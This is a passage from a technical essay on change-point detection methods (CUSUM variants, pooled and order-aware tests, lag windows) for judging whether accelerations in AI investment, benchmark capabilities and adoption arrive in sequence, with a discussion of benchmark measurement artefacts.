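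Agreement between the alarms is also weak evidence about the lag. By the same normal approximation, two alarms fall within the two-quarter limit 22% of the time when the breaks coincide, 20% when they are four quarters apart and 15% when they are eight quarters apart. Two alarms in neighbouring quarters therefore give an analyst almost no reason to favour simultaneous breaks over a one-year lag. To accept 90% of simultaneous breaks, the rule would have to allow alarms almost 15 quarters apart.

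The rule does make false alarms rare. At this threshold, two independent charts would both give false alarms within two quarters of each other less than once in 40,000 years. That is far more protection than a record of a few years needs, so there is plenty of room to relax the rule.

Comparing estimated break dates is better than comparing alarm dates because estimated dates leave out most of the time the sum took to climb. They are still uncertain, but their errors cluster around zero and only a minority are large. When the breaks coincide, the large-sample distribution puts two estimated dates within two quarters of each other about 43% of the time, compared with about 25% for alarm dates.

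That is still less than half, so a strict limit on the gap between estimated dates would also reject most shared breaks. The analyst has to compare the gap with its margin of error. But Eo and Morley (2015) note that a widely used method tends to make confidence intervals for break dates too narrow, which would make ordinary estimation error look like a real lag.

### When the dates really are shared

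Simultaneity is the right assumption when one cause acts directly on every series. *Common breaks in means and in variances for panel data* (2010) gives the examples of a credit crunch that affects every company's stock returns, an oil price shock that affects every country's output and a tax change that alters each firm's incentive to invest. The AI equivalents mostly lie within a single stage. A change in the tax treatment of data centres could alter capital spending at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the same quarter. One important model can move two benchmark indices on the day evaluators score it. A change in accounting rules can also make several series break on the same date, so a shared date may be a sign that the break isn't real.

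When the series break at the same time, pooling them cuts the average detection delay in the example from 10 quarters to 3.3. Bai and colleagues showed that pooling also makes the estimated break date more precise.

The gain matters most just after a break. *Non-asymptotic inference for multivariate change point detection* (2023) simulated 100 days of data with the change in the final week, to imitate studies that track people's health through their phones. Doubling the number of measured features from 10 to 20 made every method more likely to detect the change. The paper concludes that with so few days after the change, detection is feasible only if many features change at once. With enough series, according to the survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a common break can be dated precisely even with a single observation on one side of it. Three series are far too few for that.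 One quarter after a break, each series in the example has a squared signal of 0.975, so the three together reach 2.9, far below 14.

Dating breaks is easier still if every series also follows the same equation with the same coefficients. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) explains that breaks in such a panel can be closer together than the fixed share of the record that ordinary time-series methods require between them. Capital spending at several cloud companies might come close to meeting this condition, but a panel that mixes spending, benchmark scores and revenue does not.

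Requiring agreement also makes sense when one series may be faulty, for example because its makers changed the method. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) deals with sensors that an attacker may have corrupted. If at most one is corrupt, the analyst can divide the sensors into three groups, pool the readings within each group and declare a change when two groups have raised an alarm. One corrupt sensor then can't trigger that decision alone or prevent it. With nine sensors in three groups, the delay is in theory about a third as long as under a rule that waits for alarms from two individual sensors, provided that false alarms are very rare.

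A lag between groups can delay detection under this rule but can't prevent it, because the two alarms don't have to be close together. If the groups are the three AI stages, pooling assumes a shared break date only within each stage, where a shared date is most plausible. Oka and Perron's test can check that assumption.

The time between observations also affects which breaks count as simultaneous. In annual data, breaks two quarters apart will often fall in the same observation. Adding four quarters into one annual figure multiplies the shift by four and the noise by two, so a year of data carries the same evidence as before. But the analyst has to wait for the end of the year, which can use up much of the time that pooling saves.

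### The three rules compared

The gap is the time between one break and the next. All delays run from the first break. The pooled and single-chart delays are calculated along the average path, except where the table mentions noise.

| Rule | Gap | Approximate result |
|---|---|---|
| Common-date fit, 40 quarters | 0 | Keeps the whole signal |
| Common-date fit, 40 quarters | 4 quarters | Keeps 77% of the signal (21.7 of 28.0) |
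| Common-date fit, 40 quarters | 8 quarters | Keeps 64% of the signal (16.3 of 25.6) |
| Pooled chart, assumed shifts | 0 | Alarm after 3.3 quarters (4 with noise) |
| Pooled chart, assumed shifts | 4 quarters | Alarm after 10 quarters (9 with noise) |
| Pooled chart, assumed shifts | 8 quarters | Alarm after 16.7 quarters (13 with noise) |
| Pooled chart, assumed shifts | Only the first series breaks | No upward drift; noise sets off an alarm after about 42 quarters |
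| Two alarms within two quarters | 0 | Accepts about a quarter of real breaks |
| Two alarms within two quarters | 4 quarters | Accepts about 20% |
| Two alarms within two quarters | 8 quarters | Accepts about 15% |
| Chart on the first series alone, for comparison | Any | Alarm after 10 quarters |

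## Choose a rule for monitoring as data arrive

A chart of only the first series to break gave the earliest alarm when the later breaks were years apart or never came, but an analyst rarely knows which series that will be. Several rules allow for different break dates without requiring this knowledge. They differ in how much they assume about the order of the breaks and the lags between them, and stronger assumptions bring an earlier alarm only if they are roughly right.

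### Alarm at the first chart to cross

The simplest rule is to run a separate CUSUM on each series and raise an alarm as soon as any CUSUM reaches its threshold. Hadjiliadis, Zhang and Poor proposed it in 2009 for sensor networks in which each sensor sends only one message, when its own CUSUM signals. The rule doesn't require knowing the order in which breaks reach the series or the lags between them.

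Kurt and Wang (2017), in *Multi-Sensor Sequential Change Detection with Unknown Change Propagation Pattern*, describe this rule as asymptotically optimal in a minimax setting, meaning that when false alarms are extremely rare, no other rule has a noticeably shorter worst-case delay. The rule can do this well despite its simplicity because, in the worst case, the other series break much later and so contain no information about the first break.

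Running three charts also raises the chance of a false alarm. In the three-series example, each chart averages about 931 quarters between false alarms at a threshold of 5, so the first false alarm on any of the three comes after about 310 quarters on average. Raising each threshold to 6.1 brings that average back to 931 quarters and delays detection by about two quarters. This delay is modest given that monitoring all three series avoids having to guess which will move first.

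The rule's weakness is that it doesn't account for agreement between the charts. If all three are at 5.5, it raises no alarm, even though three independent charts would almost never all be that high at the same time by chance.

### Add up the separate charts

Mei's rule, from 2010, adds the separate CUSUMs together and compares the total with a threshold. It sounds much like running one CUSUM on the summed data, but Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection*, set out the two formulas side by side. Let ℓᵢ(k) be the log-likelihood ratio of series i, added up since a possible break date k. Then

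sum of separate CUSUMs = Σᵢ maxₖ ℓᵢ(k),

one CUSUM on the summed data = maxₖ Σᵢ ℓᵢ(k).

The first formula finds the best break date for each series and then adds the results, whereas the second adds the contributions of all the series first and then finds one break date for them together. Suppose inputs broke eight quarters ago and have since contributed +4, while the two unbroken series have contributed −4 each. The separate CUSUMs add up to 4 + 0 + 0 = 4. The single CUSUM has a total of 4 − 4 − 4 = −4 for that date, so it resets to zero.

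Mei showed that his rule has the shortest possible average detection delay as false alarms become very rare, but this result assumes that every series changes and that the analyst knows the distributions before and after the break. Xie and Siegmund point out that the rule loses this optimality if the analyst specifies those distributions incorrectly. They also found that allowing each series its own break date is a disadvantage when the affected series change together, though they suggest the rule for signals that reach sensors at different times.

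In the three-series example, the sum of separate CUSUMs has the same false-alarm rate as the first-alarm rule when its threshold is about 8.4. The pooled chart has slightly more false alarms. The table gives approximate average delays in quarters from the first break, allowing for noise.

| Timing of the breaks | One CUSUM on summed data | Sum of separate CUSUMs | First chart to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
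| All at once | 4 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
| Four quarters apart | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Eight quarters apart | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Only the first series breaks | 42 | 14 | 12–13 |

The two rules that keep separate charts detect a change a few quarters later if the breaks coincide, but about thirty quarters sooner if only one series breaks. The choice between these two rules matters much less.

With more series, which rule is quicker depends on how many of them change. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* compared the rules on ten simulated sensors. The highest single chart was quicker when one or two sensors changed, and the sum was quicker when three or more did. The paper also proposes a compromise that averages only the charts above a set fraction of the highest one. With a fraction of 0.6, chart values of 6, 4 and 1 would give an average of 5, because the cut-off of 3.6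 excludes the 1. In simulations with 1 to 20 affected sensors, this relative cut-off detected changes sooner than a fixed one.

An analyst who wants confirmation from a second series can use the lowest charts instead. In their survey, Xie and colleagues describe a rule that detects when at least η of N series have changed by adding the N − η + 1 smallest CUSUMs. To detect a change in at least two of three series, the rule adds the two smallest. Charts at 9, 0.5 and 0.3 give only 0.8, while charts at 9, 6 and 0.3 give 6.3. Stronger evidence in the first series alone would not raise either sum. The rule works for any lag between the changes, provided the first lasts until the second appears.

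### Keep the evidence when a change fades

A jump in level breaks that condition because it changes growth only briefly. A jump of four standard deviations adds 3.5 to a chart tuned to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The chart then loses 0.5 a quarter on average and returns to near zero after seven quarters, or 21 months. Model releases probably lag capital spending by 25 months, so the matching jump in capabilities would come just after the evidence from spending had disappeared.

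*Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* solves this by replacing each chart's current value with its highest value so far:

G(t) = max(G(t−1), S(t)).

The rule then adds the G values. With two such jumps, eight quarters apart, the total reaches about 7, while the sum of the current values would never get much above 3.5. For a single series, using the chart's highest value instead of its current value makes no difference, because both first cross a threshold at the same moment.

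However, G never falls, so random peaks accumulate. By Siegmund's formula, the highest value on the chart of an unchanged series has a median of about 2.3 after 40 quarters and 4.5 after 400. The maxima of three unchanged series would therefore typically add up to about 7 after ten years, as much as the two real jumps. A sensible adjustment is to keep each maximum only for the longest plausible lag, and to set the threshold by simulating unchanged series over the same window.

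### Use a known order with random lags

An analyst who knows the order of the breaks can use a rule that looks for the second break only after the first. Raghavan and Veeravalli developed this approach in 2010. In their model, the first series has a small probability ρ of breaking in each period. Once it has broken, the second series has a probability λ of breaking in each period, including the period when the first breaks. Each later series depends on the one before it in the same way. The lag between one break and the next therefore follows a geometric distribution with a mean of (1 − λ)/λ periods.

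For three series, the test keeps three running scores. R₁ measures the evidence that only the first series has broken, R₂ that the first two have, and R₃ that all three have. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the likelihood ratios of the newest observations, and let a prime mark the previous period's score. In the form that Kurt and Wang give, the updates are:

R₁ = L₁ · (1 − λ)(1 + R₁′) / (1 − ρ)

R₂ = L₁L₂ · (1 − λ)(λ + λR₁′ + R₂′) / (1 − ρ)

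R₃ = L₁L₂L₃ · (λ² + λ²R₁′ + λR₂′ + R₃′) / (1 − ρ)

R₁ doesn't contain L₂ or L₃, so series that haven't broken yet can't lower it. The odds that at least one break has happened are ρ(R₁ + R₂ + R₃), and the alarm goes off when they reach 1/α, which is 20 to 1 for α = 5%. The probability that the alarm comes before the first break is then at most α.

Take ρ = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and shifts of 1, with the series breaking at the start of quarters 1, 5 and 9. If every observation has its average effect and the scores start at zero, the probabilities develop as follows:

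| After quarter | No break yet | First only | First two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 11% | 1% | under 1% |
| 8 | 28% | 20% | 45% | 7% |
| 10 | 4% | 7% | 45% | 44% |
| 12 | under 1% | 1% | 21% | 78% |

The alarm comes after quarter 10. By then it is almost certain that something has changed, but it is about equally likely that two series have broken or all three. This test's main advantage is that it reports both kinds of probability, so one calculation can provide the early warning and show how far a change has spread.

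Geometric lags describe AI poorly because the most likely lag is always zero. In quarterly data, a mean lag of 25 months requires a λ of about 0.11. That gives a 29% chance of a lag of two quarters or less, although the shortest lag in the lag table is eight months. An analyst can reduce this chance by adding hidden steps for the data centre and the training run. These steps have no series of their own, so their likelihood ratio is always 1. With mean waits of 15, 7 and 3 months, the chance falls to about 15%, and more steps would reduce it further.

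### When the order is unknown

Kurt and Wang keep the geometric lags but let the series break in any order. L series can break in L! orders, which is 6 for three series and over 3.6 million for ten. Their main rule, the multichart test, runs the known-order test for every possible order and raises an alarm as soon as any of them crosses its threshold.

Kurt and Wang prove that this rule's delay is as short as possible, to a first approximation, when α is close to zero. Their proof needs one correction, because it applies the false-alarm limit for a single test, α, to the earliest alarm from any test. With three series there are six tests, and the probability that at least one gives a false alarm can be as high as 6α. Raising the threshold on the logarithm of the total score by log 6, or about 1.8, brings the limit back to α. In the three-series example, this adds about 3.6 quarters to the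 delay while only one series has broken and 1.2 once all three have. The increase is probably a little more than necessary, because the six tests use the same data. It doesn't affect the theorem, because it is constant while the threshold grows without limit.

The theorem itself says little about lags of a year or more. Its leading formula for the delay is

|log α| / (L·D + |log(1 − ρ)|),

where D is the average evidence from one observation after a break, or d²/2 for a shift of d. The formula counts evidence from all L series, as if they had all broken at once. That is accurate only if false alarms are so rare that the detection delay is much longer than the lags. For three series with shifts of 1 and α = 5%, the formula gives two periods, far too few for staggered breaks to have reached every series. Kurt and Wang's proof also needs λ to be at least 0.67 in this case, which means an average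 lag of less than half a period. They suspect that this condition is stricter than necessary, because a version in which each sensor sends only one bit per period still seemed to be optimal at λ = 0.3.

They also tried two alternatives that each need only one test. The first averages over all the orders, resetting them to equal weight in every period, even after the data have started to favour one. This may be why it generally did worse than the multichart test.

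The second is much cheaper to compute and estimates the order from the separate CUSUMs:

1. Update each series' own CUSUM.
2. Rank the series whose CUSUM is above a cut-off ξ, with the highest first, since a series that broke earlier has had longer to climb.
3. Put the remaining series after them in random order, because low CUSUMs contain little information about the order.
4. Update the known-order test using this order, and repeat in the next period.

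If ξ is too low, random peaks determine the order and cause more false alarms. If it is too high, the test is slow to recognise which series have changed. Kurt and Wang recommend choosing ξ by simulation. With three AI stages there is little reason to use this shortcut, since six tests take almost no computing time. With ten or more separate series, the shortcut becomes necessary.

### At which lags the wrong assumption costs most

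Kurt and Wang simulated three sensors with ρ = 0.01, a shift of one standard deviation and ξ = 3. They compared their rules with the known-order test and two deliberately limited tests. One assumed all three sensors change at the same moment. The other used only the sensor that changed first, which in practice an analyst would have to identify beforehand.

| λ | Mean lag to the next sensor (periods) | Mean time from first to last (periods) | Chance that all three change together |
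|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 198 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 18 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 81% |

The known-order test was the fastest at every setting, and Kurt and Wang's rules came closer to it as λ increased. Wrongly assuming simultaneous change did the most harm at λ = 0.01 and less as the lags got shorter. The test on the first sensor alone did best with very long lags and fell furthest behind at λ = 0.9, where the two sensors it ignored had usually changed too.

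Whether the other two sensors help depends on how long the lag is compared with the time needed to detect the first break. With these settings and α = 5%, one sensor alone needs about 15 periods to provide enough evidence. At λ = 0.01, the second sensor changes within that time in only 15% of cases, so the other two mostly add noise. At λ = 0.1, the second sensor changes in time in 81% of cases, so it usually adds evidence.

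The likely AI lags fall between these extremes. In quarterly data, λ is about 0.11 for the 25-month lag from capital spending to capabilities and about 0.33 for the six-month lag from capabilities to adoption. Assuming simultaneous breaks should therefore do more harm between the first two stages than between the last two.

### Estimate the delays and align the series

If the same signal reaches each series after a fixed delay, an analyst can shift the series to line up their breaks and then pool them. Xie, Xie and Moustakides (2019), in *Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection for Seismic Tremors*, do this without knowing the delays. They choose one sensor as the reference and use its recent readings as a first guess at the signal. For each other sensor, they find the shift, up to a maximum delay, that best matches the guess. They then combine the aligned readings into a better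 guess and repeat until the estimated delays settle. Finally, they run a CUSUM on the combined signal to decide whether to raise an alarm.

In simulations with 50 sensors and delays of up to 20 periods, alignment detected a shift of 0.1 standard deviations much sooner than the first-alarm rule did. For a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, the first-alarm rule could be quicker if the analyst accepted frequent false alarms, partly because it had the advantage of being set to the exact size of the shift. Alignment was quicker when false alarms had to be rare.

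They also applied it to two hours of recordings from 13 seismic sensors at Parkfield, California. The three main peaks in the detection statistic came 9.6, 3.3 and 0.8 seconds after the recorded times of three small earthquakes. But the longest delay they allowed between sensors was 0.4 seconds, or 100 readings. Lags between AI series last many months but span fewer readings, because the data arrive only monthly or quarterly.

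Alignment also requires waiting for the last series. Suppose the analyst knows the lags exactly and the breaks in the three-series example are four quarters apart. The last break comes eight quarters after the first, and the pooled chart needs another 3.3 quarters to detect it. The alarm therefore comes 11.3 quarters after the first break, compared with 10 for a chart on the first series alone. For shifts of 0.5, alignment takes 8 + 13.3 = 21.3 quarters and the single chart takes 40. Alignment is therefore useful for detecting weak changes and for confirming a sequence once the downstream data have arrived. It also suits series within one stage, such as cloud revenue at several companies, where the delays are shorter and the signals are more likely to have the same shape.

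### What AI data violate

All these rules were designed for cleaner data than we have on AI. The most serious problem may be the baseline, because the CUSUM depends on the distribution before the break, which a short record can only roughly estimate. With 16 quarters of independent data, the estimated mean has a standard error of 0.25 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the average time between false alarms on a chart with a threshold of 5 falls from about 930 quarters to 140. Raising the threshold to about 8.5 would restore the original rate, but if the baseline was right, the alarm would come about seven quarters later than with a threshold of 5.

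The distribution after the break is even less certain, so an analyst can run several charts on each series, tuned for example to shifts of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and use the highest value. Each chart still updates from its last value, so the analyst doesn't have to search past dates. Running several charts requires somewhat higher thresholds, which the analyst can find by simulation.

AI series are also not independent. One model can change the results on several benchmarks, and one chip shortage can affect both spending and revenue. If the noise in each pair of series has a correlation of 0.5, the pooled chart gives a false alarm about every 61 quarters instead of every 740. The known-order and multichart tests have the same weakness because they multiply likelihood ratios as if the series were independent. Using a joint likelihood solves this in principle, but the analyst then has to estimate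 the correlations from a short record. The first-alarm rule is safer here because each chart uses only its own series, so correlation between series doesn't make any chart signal more often. Carry-over from one period to the next still affects every rule.

Capability scores also arrive irregularly, because they depend on model releases. In a month without a new score, the analyst can set that series' likelihood ratio to 1 and update the lag probabilities as usual. A score that arrives after six months covers six months of growth, so its expected shift is six times the monthly shift. Treating it as an ordinary monthly reading would make the growth accumulated over a long gap look like an acceleration.

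Finally, Kurt and Wang assume that every series shifts by the same amount. Estimating the order from the separate CUSUMs depends on this assumption, but the known-order test doesn't, because each likelihood ratio can use its own shift size. Suppose inputs shift by 0.5 and capabilities shift by 1 eight quarters later. Fourteen quarters after the input shift, the capabilities chart is at about 3 and the inputs chart is at only 1.75. With a cut-off of 3, the method would wrongly put capabilities first.

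### Match the rule to what the analyst knows

For AI, the first-alarm rule is the best default for an early warning because it depends least on the lags, which are uncertain by years, the shift sizes, which are mostly guesses, and the correlations between series. The known-order test is a useful second step for judging how far a change has spread, provided the analyst tries several values of λ and reports how much the probabilities change.

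| What the analyst knows | For the earliest warning | To confirm a sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither order nor lags; perhaps only one series will break | First chart to cross | Sum of the two smallest charts |
| Neither order nor lags; most series should break within a year or two | Sum of separate CUSUMs | Sum of the two smallest charts |
| Order, rough lags and shift sizes | Known-order test, using the probability of any break | Known-order test, using the probability that all three have broken |
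| Rough lags and shift sizes, but not the order | One test per order, or an estimated order if there are many series | The order whose test has the highest score, and its probability that all three have broken |
| Order and fairly exact lags; small shifts | Aligned and pooled series, if the lags are short compared with the time one chart needs | Aligned and pooled series |
| No shift sizes | First chart to cross, with several charts per series | Sum of the two smallest, using each series' highest chart |
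| Changes are likely to fade | First chart to cross | Sum of each chart's highest recent value |

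## Set lag windows and alarm levels, and read an incomplete sequence

The lag window is the period after an upstream alarm in which a downstream alarm still counts as part of the same sequence. The analyst has to set its length before any alarm arrives. A wider window includes more real sequences but also more coincidences.

### What a wider window costs

Suppose three independent charts, one per stage, each give a false alarm once in 40 quarters on average. After a false alarm on inputs, the chance of one on capabilities within the next w quarters is 1 − e^(−w/40), and the same goes for adoption after capabilities. False sequences in the expected order therefore occur at a rate of

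(1/40) · (1 − e^(−w/40))² per quarter.

That is about once in 1,200 quarters, or 300 years, if each step can take up to 8 quarters, and about once in 17,000 quarters if each step can take up to 2.

The narrow window also rejects most real sequences. On a chart tuned to a shift of one standard deviation, a threshold of about 2 gives one false alarm in 40 quarters. After a break of that size, alarm times have a standard deviation of about 4 quarters, so the gap between two alarms has a standard deviation of about 5.7 quarters. The last column assumes a true lag of 8 quarters and uses a normal approximation.

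| Longest gap per step | False ordered sequence, independent charts | Chance of accepting one real step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 quarters | once in 17,000 quarters | 7% |
| 4 quarters | once in 4,400 quarters | 16% |
| 8 quarters | once in 1,200 quarters | 42% |
| 16 quarters | once in 370 quarters | 84% |

A 16-quarter window accepts twice as many real steps as an 8-quarter one, and false sequences are still more than 90 years apart. The two steps can also have different windows. The maxima in the lag table allow about 21 quarters from capital spending to a released model and another 9 from release to use by firms. With those windows, a false sequence would occur about once in 490 quarters (about 122 years).

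These rates make a single match look more convincing than it is, because they include the rarity of the first alarm. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (2015) describes a method that starts from the events that happened. It counts how often one kind of event, such as an epidemic, follows another, such as a flood, within a window, and compares the count with chance. *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?* (2020) gives a version for evenly spaced observations, in which the number of chance matches follows a binomial distribution if the leading events are further apart than the window.

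With an 8-quarter window, a false alarm on inputs has an 18% chance of being followed by a capabilities alarm by coincidence. The chance of this happening two times out of two is 3%. The AI record has only one or two candidate sequences, so a match is weak evidence unless something besides the timing supports it.

### Shared causes of false alarms

All of these figures assume that the charts are independent. If a shared cause instead makes each later false alarm follow the earlier one half the time, the rate of false sequences becomes 1/40 × 1/2 × 1/2, or once in 160 quarters. The chance of a false sequence in a 19-quarter record is then about 11%, up from under 2% with independent charts and an 8-quarter window.

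Dependence between series increases false sequences more than widening the window does. Widening the window from 2 quarters to 8 makes false sequences 14 times as common, whereas dependence makes them about 100 times as common as they were with the 2-quarter window. Narrowing the window removes few of the false sequences caused by dependence, because a shared cause often affects several series in the same quarter. Setting a minimum gap between estimated break dates removes more.

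Raising the thresholds has the same limitation. Doubling each chart's average run length to 80 quarters makes independent false sequences about seven times rarer and delays each alarm by a little over one quarter. But it makes dependent false sequences only twice as rare, because a single chance event can start one.

The most obvious shared cause is that several capability measures score the same models, so alarms from the ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index count as one alarm for the capabilities stage. The choice of scale can also make measures appear to agree. Epoch AI made its mathematics index comparable with the ECI by rescaling it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. The similar growth of the two indices between those models therefore isn't evidence that they agree, although a linear rescaling can't create a bend in the trend.

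Changed task sets are harder to correct for. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimated rate of progress rose sharply. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. New models also contributed to that estimate, so the analyst should compare old and new models on the tasks that both versions share. METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The new tasks include some that are far longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the analyst should run the same check for this date.

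Adoption surveys have a similar problem. If a survey stops asking whether firms use AI in production and starts asking whether they use it anywhere in the business, reported use will jump even if firms' behaviour hasn't changed. A total can also speed up when none of its parts does, because the faster-growing parts become a larger share of it. Todd reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If two companies grow at steady rates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in a year when the faster one starts with a tenth of it, and 6.8-fold in a year when it starts with half.

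Finally, several charts may share a poor baseline. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* takes the ECI record back to December 2021 but warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR raised a similar concern after reviewing Anthropic's internal data. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a return to normal would look like an acceleration in every series that used those years as its baseline.

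### Do the ECI and the time horizon share an artefact?

The 2024 accelerations that Epoch AI reports in the ECI and the time horizon may both come from the tests rather than the models.

In Epoch AI's mathematics index, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

σ(a·(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The ECI applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks. Suppose newer tests separate models 1.5 times as sharply as older ones and the fit misses this. A rise of 1 in ability then looks like a rise of 1.5, so steady progress seems to speed up by half when the newer tests take over. The fit can correct for this only if enough models have taken both kinds of test and if all the tests follow the same curve. Newer tests also lean towards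 mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, so the index may have started to measure reasoning models' strengths more heavily just as those models arrived.

The time horizon trend could bend for a related reason, since it is measured on both very short tasks and much longer ones. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task that needs ten such steps in a row rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress could therefore appear to speed up as models moved from short tasks to long ones.

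Some evidence suggests that the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was almost flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

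But this particular unevenness doesn't explain the acceleration. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Between GPT-4 and o1, most of the progress was on the easy stretch, and the horizon doubled about every 6.3 months. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, it doubled about every 3.4 months, even though each doubling was harder. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, and even 5 hours would mean a doubling every 4.8 months.

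Errors in the human times don't explain it either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The time horizons changed considerably, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor shifts the line without changing its slope. The slope could change if stronger programmers had attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether they had.

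The best check would be to run every frontier model since 2022 on one fixed set of tasks that separates models about equally well at every level of difficulty. If the bend remained, a change in the tests could not be the cause. Refitting the ECI with only benchmarks from before 2024 would take less work, but many of those are probably too easy for recent models. Epoch AI has already checked for a simpler artefact, in which more frequent releases look like faster progress, by interpolating daily scores between record-setting models. It reached the same broad conclusions.

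Measures from real work would also help, because they don't depend on benchmark design. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour internal research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures start too late to test the 2024 acceleration, but could eventually be used to test a later one. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers. It finds that the length of real tasks agents could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than in projections from METR's chart.

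An acceleration can also be limited to a few kinds of task. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. In METR's November tests, by contrast, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A break that affects only checkable tasks still counts as a break in capabilities, but it is less likely to spread to most firms.

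### Fix the window, then simulate

An analyst who chooses the window after seeing the dates can make almost any sequence look rare. Suppose the gaps turn out to be two quarters each and the analyst reports a two-quarter window, which has a false-alarm rate of once in 17,000 quarters. If the analyst would also have accepted gaps of eight quarters, the true rate is once in 1,200 quarters. If the analyst would also have accepted any of the six possible orders, it is about once in 200. The analyst should therefore fix the series, thresholds, expected order, expected lags and windows before estimating any break dates.

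Simulation then shows how often that exact procedure goes wrong. Siegmund, Siegmund and Donner (2016), in *CoinCalc*, provide software for event coincidence analysis that can compare real matches with those in artificial event series. For AI, the artificial series have to keep the correlations between the real ones, because shuffling each series separately would remove the main source of false sequences:

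1. Fit a trend to each series, including any break that seems real, and keep the residuals.
2. Draw blocks of several consecutive quarters at random, taking the same quarters from every series. This preserves both the carry-over within a series and the correlations between series.
3. Add the residuals to trends with no break.
4. Apply the real release dates and missing values, then run the whole monitor, including the estimation of its baseline.
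5. Repeat this several thousand times, count the false alarms and false sequences, and adjust the thresholds until the rates are acceptable.

For benchmark scores, it is better to draw whole models than quarters, so that an unusually strong model affects every measure that includes it.

The simulation can reproduce only the kinds of dependence in the record. With 19 quarters, an estimated correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.23, so the analyst should also try correlations of, say, 0.25 and 0.5. Scale revisions and new task sets are too rare for resampling to capture reliably, but the analyst can add them by hand, for example by making both capability measures jump in a randomly chosen quarter.

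### When nothing has happened downstream

Usually, a break has appeared upstream but not yet downstream. The lack of a downstream alarm is some evidence that the break won't spread, but the strength of that evidence depends on how soon an alarm should have come.

Let p be the prior probability that the break will propagate, and let S be the probability that a propagating break would still be undetected by now. If the break propagates, the chance of silence so far is S. If it doesn't, silence is certain. (Downstream false alarms are about equally likely in both cases, so they roughly cancel out.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that the break will still propagate is

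P = pS / (pS + 1 − p).

In terms of odds, silence multiplies the starting odds p/(1 − p) by S.

The prior, p, has to allow for the upstream alarm being false. If the analyst gives a 75% chance that the upstream break is real and an 80% chance that a real one would spread, p is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. S has to cover the whole wait for an alarm, including the propagation lag, the publication delay and the detection delay.

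If the wait is exponential with a mean of m quarters, S = e^(−t/m) after t quarters. The table starts from p = 0.6. Its last column assumes that no alarm can come in the first four quarters and that the wait after that is exponential with a mean of four more quarters.

| Quarters of silence | P, mean wait 8 | P, mean wait 16 | P, minimum 4, mean wait 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 54% | 60% |
| 8 | 36% | 48% | 36% |
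| 16 | 17% | 36% | 7% |

The last column is more realistic because new capital spending can't produce a better model overnight. During the minimum wait, the absence of the next break isn't evidence of anything, but after that it counts more heavily than it would under the plain exponential.

The absence of a downstream alarm is also little evidence against weak propagation, because a small downstream shift takes so long to detect that S stays high for years. The result is sensitive to p, the starting probability of propagation. After eight quarters without an alarm, and with a mean wait of eight quarters, the probability of propagation falls to 14% if p is 0.3 and to 60% if p is 0.8.

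Assuming a longer lag makes the hypothesis more probable after the same wait. After 16 quarters without the expected break, doubling the mean wait from 8 quarters to 16 raises P from 17% to 36%. If the analyst keeps revising the mean wait to twice the time already elapsed, S is always e^(−0.5) and P stays at 48%, so further waiting can't count against the hypothesis.

An analyst who is unsure of the lag should include that uncertainty from the start. Suppose mean waits of 8 and 16 quarters seem equally likely. After 16 quarters without a signal, the probability P that the break is propagating has fallen to 27%. If it is propagating, the longer mean wait now has a 73% chance of being the right one. The same update therefore raises the estimated lag and lowers P.

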